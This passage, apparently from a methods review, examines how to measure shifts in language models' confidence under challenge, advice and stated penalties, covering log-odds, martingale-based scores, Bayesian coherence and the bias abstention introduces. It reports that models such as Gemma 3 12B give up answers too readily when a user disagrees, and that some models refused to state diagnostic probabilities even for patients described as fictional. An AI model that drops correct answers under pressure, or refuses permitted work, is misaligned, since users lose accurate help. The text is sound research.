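If a model changes its answer after a challenge, its confidence before and after may refer to different propositions. Suppose a model is 0.60 confident in nitrofurantoin, the user objects, and the model switches to ciprofloxacin with a confidence of 0.80. Only one of the drugs can be right, so confidence in nitrofurantoin can now be at most 0.20, a fall of at least 0.40. A researcher who subtracted the two stated figures would miss this fall and report that the model had become more confident, because confidence in its current answer rose by 0.20.

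*The Civilization Framework* (2026) reports an exploratory result that shows how large this effect can be. Models with limited means of checking facts committed to an answer, then received a wrong answer from another source. Their stated confidence rose by an average of 29.2 points in the 81 cases where they changed their answer and by 10.6 points in the 128 cases where they kept it. The average across all cases, 17.8 points, describes neither group well. The 29.2-point rise almost certainly does not reflect greater confidence in the answers the models had just abandoned.

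Kumaran and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by recording the probability of every option at both times and tracking the option the model chose first, even if it later switched to another. With verbal confidence, the researcher has to name the original answer in the second question, for example by asking how likely it is that nitrofurantoin is correct.

Until a model has answered, a researcher has no specific answer whose probability can be tracked. In a multiple-choice test, the researcher can ask for the probability of each option before and after reasoning. For an open question, the closest equivalent is CALIBER's comparison of the chance that the model will find a right answer with the chance that the answer it found is right.

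### Probability or log-odds?

Subtracting probabilities treats a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 as larger than one from 0.90 to 0.98. The usual alternative is to subtract log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability $p$ are

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Change in confidence | Shift in probability | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.41 |
| 0.90 to 0.98 | +0.08 | +1.69 |

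In log-odds, the rise from 0.90 to 0.98 is about four times as large as the rise from 0.50 to 0.60. The size of a shift in log-odds measures how strong the evidence must be to justify it. If evidence is 1.5 times as likely to appear when an answer is right as when it is wrong, a calibrated model should move from 0.50 to 0.60, or from 0.90 to 0.93. Both are shifts of 0.41 in log-odds. A move from 0.90 to 0.98 would require evidence about 5.4 times as likely to appear when the answer is right as when it is wrong.

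The choice of scale can reverse the sign of the average shift. If confidence rises from 0.50 to 0.60 on one question and falls from 0.98 to 0.90 on another, the mean shift is +0.01 in probability but −0.64 in log-odds.

Probability is the better scale for working out points, because the expected score of an answer rises linearly with its probability of being right. With a penalty of 1, moving from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.20 points to the value of answering, and moving from 0.90 to 0.98 adds 0.16. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if its probability of being right is above 0.909. The first move then adds nothing, because the model should abstain and score 0 at both 0.50 and 0.60. The second adds 0.78 points on average, because the model should abstain at 0.90 but answer at 0.98.

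High confidence also leaves little room for a further rise. When Gemma 3 12B could not see its original answer, the adviser's agreement raised its confidence in that answer by 0.17. When it could see the answer, the estimated effect of agreement was only 0.01. Kumaran and colleagues attribute most of the difference to a ceiling effect, because confidence was already mostly above 0.9 when the answer was visible.

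Log-odds are harder to use with verbal confidence because they are infinite at 0 and 1, and models often claim to be 100% sure. The researcher has to replace 1 with a slightly smaller number. When confidence goes from 0.90 to 1, the shift in log-odds is 2.40 if 1 is replaced with 0.99, and 4.71 if it is replaced with 0.999. If a model often reports 100%, this arbitrary choice could determine most of the average shift.

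### Asking twice in one conversation

A model may become more confident in its first answer simply because it can see that answer. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by giving Gemma 3 12B a second prompt with no advice. The model's average confidence in its original answer rose by 0.21 when they left the answer visible, but changed by only 0.001 when they replaced it with "xx".

The model evidently processed the question again instead of just copying the answer it saw, but it still gave its earlier choice extra weight. In another test, it had to pick the even number from a pair, which it could do perfectly. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced its earlier answer with the wrong number, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its own correct answer was visible.

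Longer conversations may have the opposite effect in some models. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) tested three models by asking a question and then making four neutral requests to elaborate. Between the first and fifth replies, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by an average of 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 when it was asked the same question five times in separate conversations. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro moved by less than a point. The evidence is weak because each model received only 15 questions in the long conversations. Claude's fall came mainly from five open-ended questions with no single right answer, so its confidence on them does not measure a chance of being correct. On the factual and technical questions, confidence was already between 98% and 100% and hardly moved.

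If the first figure is visible, the model could also repeat it for consistency, which would hide a real shift. This could happen in CALIBER, because the model writes both figures in the same reply. The 30-billion-parameter model's large drops in confidence show that it did not merely copy its prior, but the smaller model's modest shifts might have been larger if its first figure had been hidden.

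Asking a model for its confidence can also change its answers. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) describes attempts to talk models out of their answers over several rounds. Asking the models to rate their confidence with each answer made them easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set. The researchers had expected the opposite, because psychologists have found that people who repeatedly state an attitude hold it more firmly.

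Measuring the prior and posterior in separate conversations avoids most of these effects. Imran and colleagues used one copy of a model for the prior and another for the posterior, so neither measurement could influence the other. This is impossible with a human subject, who will remember the first question. In a study of persuasion, researchers could also run conversations without asking for confidence, to measure how often the model changes its answer in that case.

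## How large should a confidence shift be?

Measuring a shift accurately does not show whether the model's confidence moved by the right amount. If researchers know the strength of the evidence the model received between the two measurements, they can use Bayes' rule to calculate the right amount exactly. Otherwise, they can check many shifts for patterns that a rational agent would not produce.

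### One update in full

Suppose a model is 0.70 confident in nitrofurantoin and then consults a pharmacy student, who approves 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the student approves nitrofurantoin, the model's confidence should become

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.7}{0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.56}{0.62} = 0.903$$

The numerator is the probability that nitrofurantoin is right and the student approves it. The denominator is the total probability that the student approves it, right or wrong. If the student objects instead, the same calculation gives 0.14/0.38, or 0.368. The arithmetic is simpler in odds. Approval is four times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one, so it multiplies the prior odds of 7 to 3 by four. An objection divides them by four.

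Confidence rises by 0.203 if the student approves, which has probability 0.62, and falls by 0.332 if the student objects, which has probability 0.38. The fall is larger but less likely, and the average posterior is $0.62 \times 0.903 + 0.38 \times 0.368 = 0.70$, the same as the prior.

This balance is the martingale property. For any prior confidence $p$,

$$E[\Delta \mid p_{\text{prior}} = p] = 0$$

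so a rational agent cannot predict the direction of its own next shift. If the model expected the student to raise its confidence on average, it should have raised it already. The property is stricter than an average shift of zero over all questions, because it has to hold separately at every level of prior confidence. It restricts only the direction of the shift. As Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, point out, an agent that has already seen most of the data can expect its next shift to be small.

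*Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) describes the property in medical terms. Once a doctor has taken a test result into account, the estimated risk should not tend to keep drifting in the same direction, although real models' estimates only approximate this. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the property to a language model that receives only its own successive answers, which should not systematically change its beliefs. Gemma 3 12B's average rise of 0.21 when it could see its earlier answer clearly violates this standard, because the direction of the change was predictable.

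### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a measurement that doesn't require knowing the right answers. They fit a straight line that predicts the shift from the prior,

$$\Delta = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, p_{\text{prior}} + \varepsilon$$

and use the estimated slope $\beta_1$ as the score. If the martingale property holds, the slope is zero. With a slope of 0.1, a claim held at 0.8 shifts on average by 0.05 more than one held at 0.3. High confidence then tends to go up relative to low confidence, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment, meaning a systematic tendency to update in favour of what one already believes. A negative slope means that high confidence tends to come down relative to low confidence.

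One study tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question. Some were forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. Others came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. In the rest, the model acted as chair of a machine-learning conference and decided whether to accept a paper based on its abstract and reviews. The models either reasoned step by step or debated with a copy of themselves. GPT-4o, as judge, then read the reasoning and recorded a probability for each step.

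With step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and kind of question. It averaged 0.037 on forecasts, 0.086 on papers and 0.103 on opinions. These slopes are for a single step, so the effect could build up over a long chain of reasoning. Telling models to consider that they might be wrong hardly helped. The average slope was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 without it. The three negative slopes all came from judging papers under a prompt that told the model to argue only for its existing belief, which is odd because that prompt should have produced the most entrenchment. When models debated forecasts, 12 of 18 slopes were negative, but none of the 18 was statistically distinguishable from zero.

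On forecasts, combinations of model and prompt with steeper slopes in either direction also had worse Brier scores. With step-by-step reasoning, forecasts were slightly better than answering 0.5 every time when the slope was zero, but worse than that when the slope was 0.04. This is a correlation across combinations, so something else about a model or prompt could affect both the slope and the Brier score, although He and colleagues say the result demonstrates causality. They acknowledge that they did not establish the same link for conference papers.

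The judge is a more serious problem, because the score may not measure the reasoning model's beliefs. GPT-4o is instructed to give its own assessment as an independent observer, and it gives its first number before reading any of the reasoning. If a model argues for one side without changing its mind, GPT-4o may gradually come to agree, and the score will then reflect the change in GPT-4o's opinion. Other models' readings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.78, and those of two human readers at 0.88 and 0.72, on 20 problems or fewer each. These correlations show that different readers form similar opinions of a text, but they don't show that those opinions match the confidence of the model that wrote it.

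The judge also receives all the steps at once, so it can see how the reasoning ends before it rates the beginning. Suppose a model starts at 0.5 on two claims, and good evidence takes it to 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other. If knowing the endings leads the judge to rate the starts at 0.6 and 0.4, the apparent shifts are +0.3 and −0.3, and the slope is +3 even though the model updated correctly. The judge is instructed to use only the current and earlier steps, but it is unclear how well GPT-4o followed this instruction.

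### Other ways to get a slope

Random error in the prior pushes the slope down. Suppose a model's confidence in a claim stays at 0.70, but the first reading happens to be 0.80. The second reading will be 0.70 on average, so confidence seems to have fallen by 0.10. A first reading that happens to be too low is followed by an apparent rise. Akke and colleagues derive the size of the effect. For a rational agent, the measured slope approaches

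$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{\mathrm{Var}(p) + \sigma^2}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the variance of the true priors and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the error in reading them. If the true priors have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the error one of 0.1, the slope is $-0.01/(0.04 + 0.01) = -0.2$. That is about twice the size of the average slope that He and colleagues found on opinions, in the opposite direction, and it comes from an agent that made no mistakes.

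Akke and colleagues correct for this by using three successive readings. In place of the variance of the prior $b_t$, they use its covariance with the reading before it, $b_{t-1}$:

$$\tilde{M} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(b_{t+1} - b_t,\; b_{t-1})}{\mathrm{Cov}(b_t,\; b_{t-1})}$$

An error in $b_{t-1}$ has no effect on the later readings, so it cannot create a false link between prior and shift. In a test on a simulated agent that followed Bayes' rule exactly, with random error added to its reported beliefs, the ordinary slope was −0.035, close to the −0.040 that the formula predicts, and the corrected slope was 0.002. The correction assumes that errors in separate readings are unrelated. It also requires at least two readings of the prior before the event, so an experiment with one reading before and one after cannot use it.

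An underconfident prior raises the slope. Suppose a model assigns 0.7 confidence to a group of claims of which 90% are true, and 0.3 to a group of which 10% are true. Perfect evidence then moves its confidence to 1 for every true claim and 0 for every false one. The average posterior is 0.9 for the first group and 0.1 for the second, so the average shifts are +0.2 and −0.2. The slope is $0.4/0.4 = +1$, about ten times the average on opinions, even though the model followed the evidence completely and its only error was that its initial confidence was too close to 0.5.

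The sign reverses when the priors are overconfident. Suppose 70% of the claims held at 0.9 are true and 30% of those held at 0.1. Evidence that settles every claim then produces average shifts of −0.2 and +0.2, which give a slope of −0.5. In general, with such evidence, the average shift at a prior of $p$ is the share of claims held at $p$ that are true, minus $p$. The slope therefore reflects only how well calibrated the priors are, not how the model handles evidence.

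Random error is therefore unlikely to explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found, because it would have made them smaller. A more plausible alternative is that the first readings were too close to 0.5. The papers' reviews were in the prompt from the beginning, so a judge that started near 0.5 and took them into account gradually would produce a positive slope even without a bias toward its initial view. The forecasts are some evidence against this explanation, since steeper slopes went with worse forecasts, which we would not expect if reasoning were only correcting overly cautious first readings. The opinions from r/ChangeMyView produced the largest average slope, but they can't be checked in a similar way because they have no agreed right answer.

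The score also misses a uniform shift in confidence, which is the simplest effect danger could have. If a warning lowers a model's confidence by 0.10 on every question, the slope is zero, even though each shift was predictable. The martingale property also requires the intercept $\beta_0$ to be zero, but the score leaves it out. A study of stakes should therefore report the mean shift beside the slope.

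### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a different test from the same property. They measure a belief's movement by its squared shift, $\Delta^2$, and its uncertainty at confidence $p$ by $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. They prove that a rational agent's expected movement equals the expected reduction in its uncertainty, so an agent that keeps changing its mind should, on average, become correspondingly more certain.

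Suppose confidence starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chance. The movement is $0.3^2 = 0.09$ either way. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.16, which is also a reduction of 0.09. The example is easy to follow, but it hides a weakness, because the two sides also match if confidence always moves from 0.5 to 0.8. That shift is entirely predictable and breaks the martingale property. Augenblick and Rabin note that their test can never detect an error in an update from exactly 0.5. The reason is visible when the difference between the two sides is written out for a single update from $p$ to $p'$:

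$$(p' - p)^2 - \bigl[p(1-p) - p'(1-p')\bigr] = (2p - 1)(p - p')$$

The first factor on the right is zero at $p = 0.5$. At other values of $p$, the average is positive if confidence tends to move towards 0.5 and negative if it tends to move further away.

The pharmacy student's case is a better example because the prior was 0.70. If the model follows Bayes' rule, its expected movement and expected reduction in uncertainty are both 0.067. Now suppose the model gives objections too much weight, so that its confidence drops to 0.10 after an objection instead of 0.368. Its expected movement is then 0.162 and its expected reduction in uncertainty is 0.122, so it moves about a third more than the reduction justifies.

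The test also works over several updates. In an example from Augenblick and Rabin, someone watches two fair coins land one after the other, starting with 0.25 confidence that both will be heads. If the first coin lands tails, confidence falls to 0, for a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, confidence rises to 0.5 and the second coin then moves it to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of $0.25 \times 0.75$.

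A single belief history can be enough to show that something is wrong. For a belief that starts at 0.5 on a question that is eventually settled, Augenblick and Rabin prove that total movement exceeds 2.07 less than 5% of the time. Each swing between 0.2 and 0.8 adds 0.36, so six swings would exceed 2.07. A model could easily move this much in a long conversation if the user keeps talking it into and out of an answer. Very small total movement is not suspicious in the same way, because a rational agent's confidence can rise in tiny steps for as long as expected bad news fails to arrive.

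Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified, and people who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. On the betting exchange Betfair, price movement nearly matched the reduction in uncertainty after Augenblick and Rabin removed very rapid changes.

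Errors in measuring beliefs raise the measured movement. If each reading has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, the excess grows by $2\sigma^2$ per update. A standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.02, nearly a third of the 0.067 in the student example. Augenblick and Rabin argue that very large random swings, if they occur in the person's actual beliefs, might be a failing that should be detected rather than noise that should be removed. The two are hard to tell apart in a language model, because repeating a question shows how much its reports vary but not whether the underlying belief is unstable.

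### Both tests on recent models

Akke and colleagues applied both tests to five models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models had to find the best candidate in large sets of chemical reactions, proteins and other materials. In each of ten rounds, a model chose a small batch of experiments, received the results from existing data and chose again. After each round, GPT-5-mini read the model's reasoning and estimated how likely the model thought it was that each ingredient belonged to the best candidate. To check these estimates, the researchers also inferred the models' beliefs from the experiments they chose. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.76.

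After corrections for random error, the slope was negative and movement was excessive at every round. The models overreacted to new results rather than sticking to their first ideas. The pattern was the same when the prompt replaced chemical names with generic labels, and when it presented the whole problem as a choice among unrelated things such as cars and birds. Beliefs moved roughly three times as much in the first update as in later ones.

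These results seem to contradict the entrenchment that He and colleagues found, but the models in that study received no new information and could change their views only through their own arguments, whereas the models here received new data in every round. A model may plausibly become more entrenched in a view when it has only its own arguments, yet drop the view too quickly when a few data points arrive.

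A negative slope may reflect overreaction, but it also appears when a model starts out too confident and then updates correctly on the evidence, as the example with overconfident priors showed. The corrections address random error but not poor calibration. The slope correction also needs a reading taken before the prior, which is not available for the first update, where beliefs moved most.

An average over many updates can also hide opposite errors. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people in experiments and in betting and financial markets react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If a language model did both equally, its average slope and excess movement could be close to zero. To detect this, researchers need to know how strong each piece of evidence is.

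### Comparing the shift with the evidence

Imran and colleagues let the model itself supply the strength of the evidence. In the example about Shakespeare and Austen, they also reverse the question and measure how probable the model finds the evidence sentence $x$ after a text that names each author as the speaker's favourite. This gives the update that Bayes' rule requires:

$$\Delta_{\text{expected}} = \log \frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}$$

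If the sentence is six times as probable for a fan of Austen as for a fan of Shakespeare, the expected update to the log odds of Shakespeare over Austen is $\log \frac{1}{6} = -1.79$. A model that assigned Shakespeare three times the probability of Austen should then assign Austen twice the probability of Shakespeare. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between expected and observed updates over 6,460 combinations of evidence, answers and preceding text.

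A correlation ignores scale. If a model made every update half the proper size in log-odds, its BCC would still be a perfect 1. In the example, its odds for Shakespeare would fall from 3:1 to about 1.2:1, so it would still favour Shakespeare even though the evidence points to Austen.

The BCC rose with model size, from 0.66 for a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters to 0.74 for one with 8 billion. Imran and colleagues conclude that larger models update more consistently with Bayes' rule. But they also fitted a line to the observed updates as a function of the expected ones, which would have a slope of 1 if a model followed Bayes' rule exactly. The slope ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 among the ten models for which they list it. The models updated in the right direction on 64% to 76% of combinations, but typically by less than half the expected amount.

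Part of this shortfall may come from the measurement. Random variation in the expected updates, for example from an awkwardly worded sentence, lowers the slope, just as error in a prior distorts the Martingale Score. The slope was also lower when the evidence sentence was less probable. All the models were trained only to predict text and had fewer than 15 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to AI assistants.

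*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) reports the correlation and the slope separately for larger assistant models. In one of its games, the model faces an opponent of one of two types and has to infer which from the opponent's moves. Both types' strategies are known, and they determine how much each move should count as evidence. The researchers asked models for their beliefs and also decoded beliefs from internal activations. In early rounds, the decoded beliefs followed Bayes' rule much better than the stated ones. For Llama 3.1 70B, the slope for decoded beliefs was about 1 at first, so the updates were the right size, but it fell below 1 as the game went on, so later updates were too small. By round 10, the correlation had dropped to less than half of its initial value.

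In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested models on a public dataset of real diabetes diagnoses. They randomly split each patient's measurements, such as age, weight and blood glucose, into two parts. A model saw the first part and answered T or F for diabetes, and they took the token probability as the prior. They then revealed the second part in the same conversation and measured the posterior. They also asked the model for the probability of the second part with and without diabetes, so that they could calculate the posterior implied by the model's own probabilities.

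The stated and calculated posteriors were far apart in all seven models. The mean squared difference was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model (a typical gap of about 0.24), and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others (typical gaps of about 0.33 to 0.50). An inconsistent model may just be bad at estimating how probable a set of measurements is, which is an unusual task. The comparison with the actual diagnoses does not depend on those estimates. For every model except GPT-4o, the stated posterior predicted the diagnosis *less* accurately than the prior, even though the model had more information.

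This could have happened even if the extra measurements made the models' diagnoses more accurate, because Pal and colleagues scored predictions with the Brier score, which heavily penalizes unjustified certainty. Suppose a model is right about 70% of patients at a confidence of 0.70, and more measurements raise its accuracy to 75% but its confidence to 0.99. Its Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.245. Token probabilities in chat models are often extreme, so overconfidence may explain some of the result. Even so, a user who acted on the posterior as a probability would have been worse off than with the prior. Pal and colleagues had also wanted to use verbal confidence, but the models often refused to give it, even though the prompt described the patients as fictional.

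### Disagreement counts for too much

Advice of a stated accuracy is the cleanest test of all, because the prompt itself contains the strength of the evidence. In their experiment on the latitudes of cities, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared Gemma 3 12B with an ideal observer that applies Bayes' rule to the model's own prior and the adviser's stated accuracy. Suppose the model is 0.75 confident, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. The ideal posterior is

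$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.75}{0.3 \times 0.75 + 0.7 \times 0.25} = 0.5625$$

In this example, the model should become much less confident but keep its answer. Gemma's average shift was 2.58 times the ideal after contrary advice, but only 1.10 times the ideal after supporting advice. A shift 2.58 times the ideal would lower the model's confidence in this example to 0.27, and it would switch answers. Both averages come from runs that hid Gemma's original answer from it. When the answer was visible, the ratio for contrary advice was still 2.0, after correcting for the confidence Gemma gained from seeing that answer.

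This kind of ratio needs some caution because it is undefined when the adviser is right half the time, which makes the ideal shift zero, and can become very large when the ideal shift is small. The average therefore depends on the mix of advisers and priors. However, the number of switches supports the same conclusion and involves no division. With two options, the ideal observer switches only if its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. The table compares this threshold with the confidence at which Gemma switched half the time.

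| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal observer switches below | Gemma 3 12B switched half the time at |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 (never) | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma treated an adviser described as 60% accurate roughly as an ideal observer would treat one who is 92% accurate.

A larger shift would not be sensible here, where the prompt gave the adviser's accuracy, but it might be in ordinary use. When somebody reports a disagreement and then offers the chance to change an answer, the answer is often wrong. A model trained on human conversation may have learned this and treated the offer as evidence in addition to the stated accuracy.

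Kumaran and colleagues also found that Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o overreacted to contrary advice. They could not make the comparison for o1-preview because its token probabilities were unavailable, and a small DeepSeek model did not follow advice at all. The study dates from July 2025, and these models are now several generations old.

Pal and colleagues ran a related test a few months later. They told models that their answer was incorrect, without giving a reason, and checked whether the models kept confident answers more often than doubtful ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the chance of keeping an answer always rises with confidence, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 over four question sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44 and Llama 3.1 8B 0.04. On SimpleQA, Llama scored −0.89, which means it tended to give up confident answers more often than doubtful ones. The scale does not measure whether a model's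 shifts are the right size. A model that gave up 90% of its doubtful answers and 80% of its confident ones after an unexplained objection could score 1 and still be far too easy to talk out of a right answer.

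## What goes wrong when confidence and abstention are measured together?

To measure how stating the stakes changes a model's confidence, a researcher needs the model's confidence on the same question before and after stating them. If the model may abstain after the stakes are stated, the second reading is often missing. The missing readings are not a random sample, so average confidence can change a lot even when the model's confidence on each question stays the same.

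In this example, a model is asked ten questions, and its confidence in its best answer is 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, a mean of 0.62. In the first run, the model has to answer all ten. In the second, the prompt states a penalty of 4, which sets the threshold for answering at 0.8. If the model follows the threshold exactly and the penalty doesn't change its confidence, it answers the first four questions and says "I don't know" to the other six.

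The true shift is 0 on every question, but a researcher who averages only the available confidence readings gets 0.875 and reports a shift of +0.255. One who enters 0 for each abstention gets 0.35 and reports −0.27. The table repeats these calculations for other penalties.

| Penalty | Threshold | Questions answered | Shift if abstentions are dropped | Shift if abstentions count as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
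| 1 | 0.5 | 7 | +0.137 | −0.090 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4 | +0.255 | −0.270 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 2 | +0.305 | −0.435 |

Both false shifts grow with the penalty, which makes them more convincing, because a response that grows with the dose is usually considered good evidence of a real effect. The cause is selection: the missing readings are missing because they are low. A larger study would not help, because 10,000 questions in the same proportions would give the same +0.255 with a very narrow margin of error.

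Selection can also reverse the sign of a real effect. If the penalty of 4 lowered the model's confidence by 0.10 on every question, only the first two would still reach 0.8. Their confidence would average 0.825, so dropping the abstentions would give a shift of +0.205, although the true shift is −0.10.

Comparing each answered question with its own earlier reading is much better, and it gives the correct shift in both examples (0 and −0.10). But it leaves out the questions the model didn't answer. If the penalty lowered confidence only on the six doubtful questions, the paired shift would still be 0. Random variation can also bias the paired shift. Suppose each reading for a question is independently 0.70 or 0.90 with equal probability, and the model answers only when the second reading is 0.90. The first readings for the answered questions average 0.80, so confidence seems to rise by 0.10.

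### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination among the answers that remain

Selection also affects the other measures. Suppose each of the ten questions now stands for a large group of questions with the same confidence, and the model is perfectly calibrated, so 95% of its answers in the first group are right, 90% in the second, and so on.

| Measure | All ten groups, forced answers | The four answered groups |
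|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.62 | 0.875 |
| Accuracy | 62% | 87.5% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The model's knowledge is the same in both columns. Its accuracy and Brier score improve because it withholds its least confident answers. Withholding them also worsens its AUROC, because it removes the easiest comparisons, those between a confident right answer and a low-confidence wrong one. The model uses its confidence perfectly when choosing which answers to withhold, but a researcher who calculated AUROC only on the answers given might conclude that high stakes make its confidence less informative.

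Calibration error stays at 0 only because this model is calibrated in every group. If it were overconfident by 0.20 in the six withheld groups and calibrated in the other four, its ECE would be 0.12 when it had to answer every question and 0 among the answers it chose to give. If it were overconfident by 0.10 in only the four answered groups, allowing it to abstain would raise its ECE from 0.04 to 0.10. Abstention can therefore make calibration look better or worse, depending on which groups are miscalibrated.

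### What can be recovered from the missing readings

Each of the six missing readings must lie between 0 and 1, so the mean over all ten questions is between 0.35 and 0.95, and the shift is between −0.27 and +0.33. Entering 0 for an abstention assumes the lowest possible value, so it is not a neutral convention.

Further assumptions narrow the range. If the model follows the threshold, each missing reading is below 0.8, which lowers the upper limit to +0.21. If the questions have five options, the most probable option has a probability of at least 0.2, which raises the lower limit to −0.15. The range still includes 0, so the direction of the shift remains unknown. The threshold assumption may also be wrong, since Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o often abstained when its confidence was well above the threshold in its prompt.

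Without such assumptions, the width of the range equals the abstention rate. If a model abstains on 4% of questions, the range is 0.04 wide, which may be narrow enough. DeepSeek abstained on 82% of questions when Kumaran and colleagues allowed it to, so its range would cover most of the scale.

Statistical methods can sometimes estimate the score a system would have had if it had not been allowed to abstain. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) does this by treating abstentions as missing data. For example, if a system answers a certain kind of question a quarter of the time, each of those answers can count four times to make up for the missing ones. The estimate requires the system to have some chance of answering every question. The model in the ten-question example never answers the last six, so no weighting can recover its performance on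 them, which could be anywhere from all wrong to all right.

Choe and colleagues also require that, for a given question, whether the system abstains is independent of how it would have scored. In their setting, this holds if the test questions are independent of the training data. The condition is harder to meet for a language model's confidence, because confidence can vary between runs and that variation can determine whether the model abstains. Suppose a model's confidence on one question is 0.75 in half of its runs and 0.85 in the other half. With a threshold of 0.8, only the 0.85 readings are recorded. Counting each of them twice to make up for the missing runs still gives an average of 0.85, although the true average is 0.80.

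Forcing the model to answer every question avoids the estimation, provided that it is forced to answer both before and after the penalty is introduced. If it can abstain after the penalty, confidence readings will still be missing for the questions it declines. The model also has to comply. In the study of diabetes diagnoses by Pal and colleagues, models often refused to state a probability, and excluding those refusals would reintroduce the selection effect. Even if the model always complies, some questions may have no answer, and its stated confidence on those will be for a guess that could never be right.

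### What the number beside "I don't know" refers to

Asking for a confidence figure in every reply, including abstentions, doesn't solve the problem either, because it can be unclear what the figure refers to when the model abstains. Suppose a model replies to the warfarin question with "I don't know" and "90%". The 90% could be its confidence in nitrofurantoin, an answer it withheld. It could also be its confidence that abstaining is the right decision, or that one of the four listed drugs is correct, even if it can't identify which.

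The choice between these meanings changes the result. If the model in the ten-question example reports the chance that its withheld answer would have been wrong, its figures for the six abstentions are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The mean over all ten questions becomes 0.68 and the measured shift becomes +0.06, a third false result, since the model's confidence has not changed. Every question now has a figure, which hides the missing data.

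Wen and colleagues describe the decision to abstain with three scores between 0 and 1: how answerable the question $x$ is, $a(x)$; how confident the model is in its response $y$, $c(x, y)$; and how well the question and the response accord with human values, $h(x)$ and $h(x, y)$. Measuring confidence and abstention together causes trouble because $c(x, y)$ depends on the response, and "I don't know" contains no candidate answer. The score therefore has no clear meaning unless the researcher also records the answer that the model withheld. Verbal confidence could also mean readiness to commit, since Kumaran found that it tracks this.

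Doubt about an answer and doubt that a question can be answered are especially easy to confuse. Wagner compared them on the same set of questions, sorted into three groups: answerable questions the model got right, answerable questions it got wrong, and unanswerable questions. The table gives each group's average on two standardised scores for Gemma 2 2B. One score comes from the token probabilities of the answer, and the other from an answerability detector trained on the model's internal activations.

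| Score | Answerable, right | Answerable, wrong | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-probability confidence | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Answerability detector | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

Token-probability confidence is low for both wrong answers and unanswerable questions, so a low value does not show which problem the model has. The detector separates out the unanswerable questions but hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The pattern was similar in the other four models. Because rightly and wrongly answered questions share a label in the detector's training, Wagner also trained it without the wrongly answered ones, and it still grouped them with the answerable questions.

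A more precise prompt makes clear what a model's confidence score refers to, but the score can still be poor, depending on the model and the question set. Wagner asked models whether they could answer a question correctly, whether the answer they had given was true, and whether the question rested on sound assumptions. On the main question set, asking models whether they could answer correctly detected unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.88 for Gemma and 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.61 to 0.66 for the Qwen models. On real Reddit questions with false assumptions, none of the prompts reached 0.70 for any model.

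A system that has to guard against both problems may need two thresholds. Wagner allowed a model to answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and to give at most 50% of its would-be wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, requiring both scores to pass their thresholds let through 12 of the 16 right answers in the test, while a threshold on token-probability confidence alone let through 5. A single score learned from both signals let through 13, but with only 16 right answers, the difference between 12 and 13 isn't meaningful. An abstention based on the single score also would not show which kind of doubt caused it.

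The grounds for abstaining may not be fully separate inside a model. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports partly overlapping internal directions that control abstention over unclear questions, missing knowledge and human values. But Du and Hu found almost no overlap between the signals for impossible problems and for harmful requests. The 2026 study covers only two models, of 3 and 4 billion parameters, and its automated judge recorded whether a model abstained, not whether its answers were right. If the overlap is real, a warning about danger could increase abstention on all three grounds at once.

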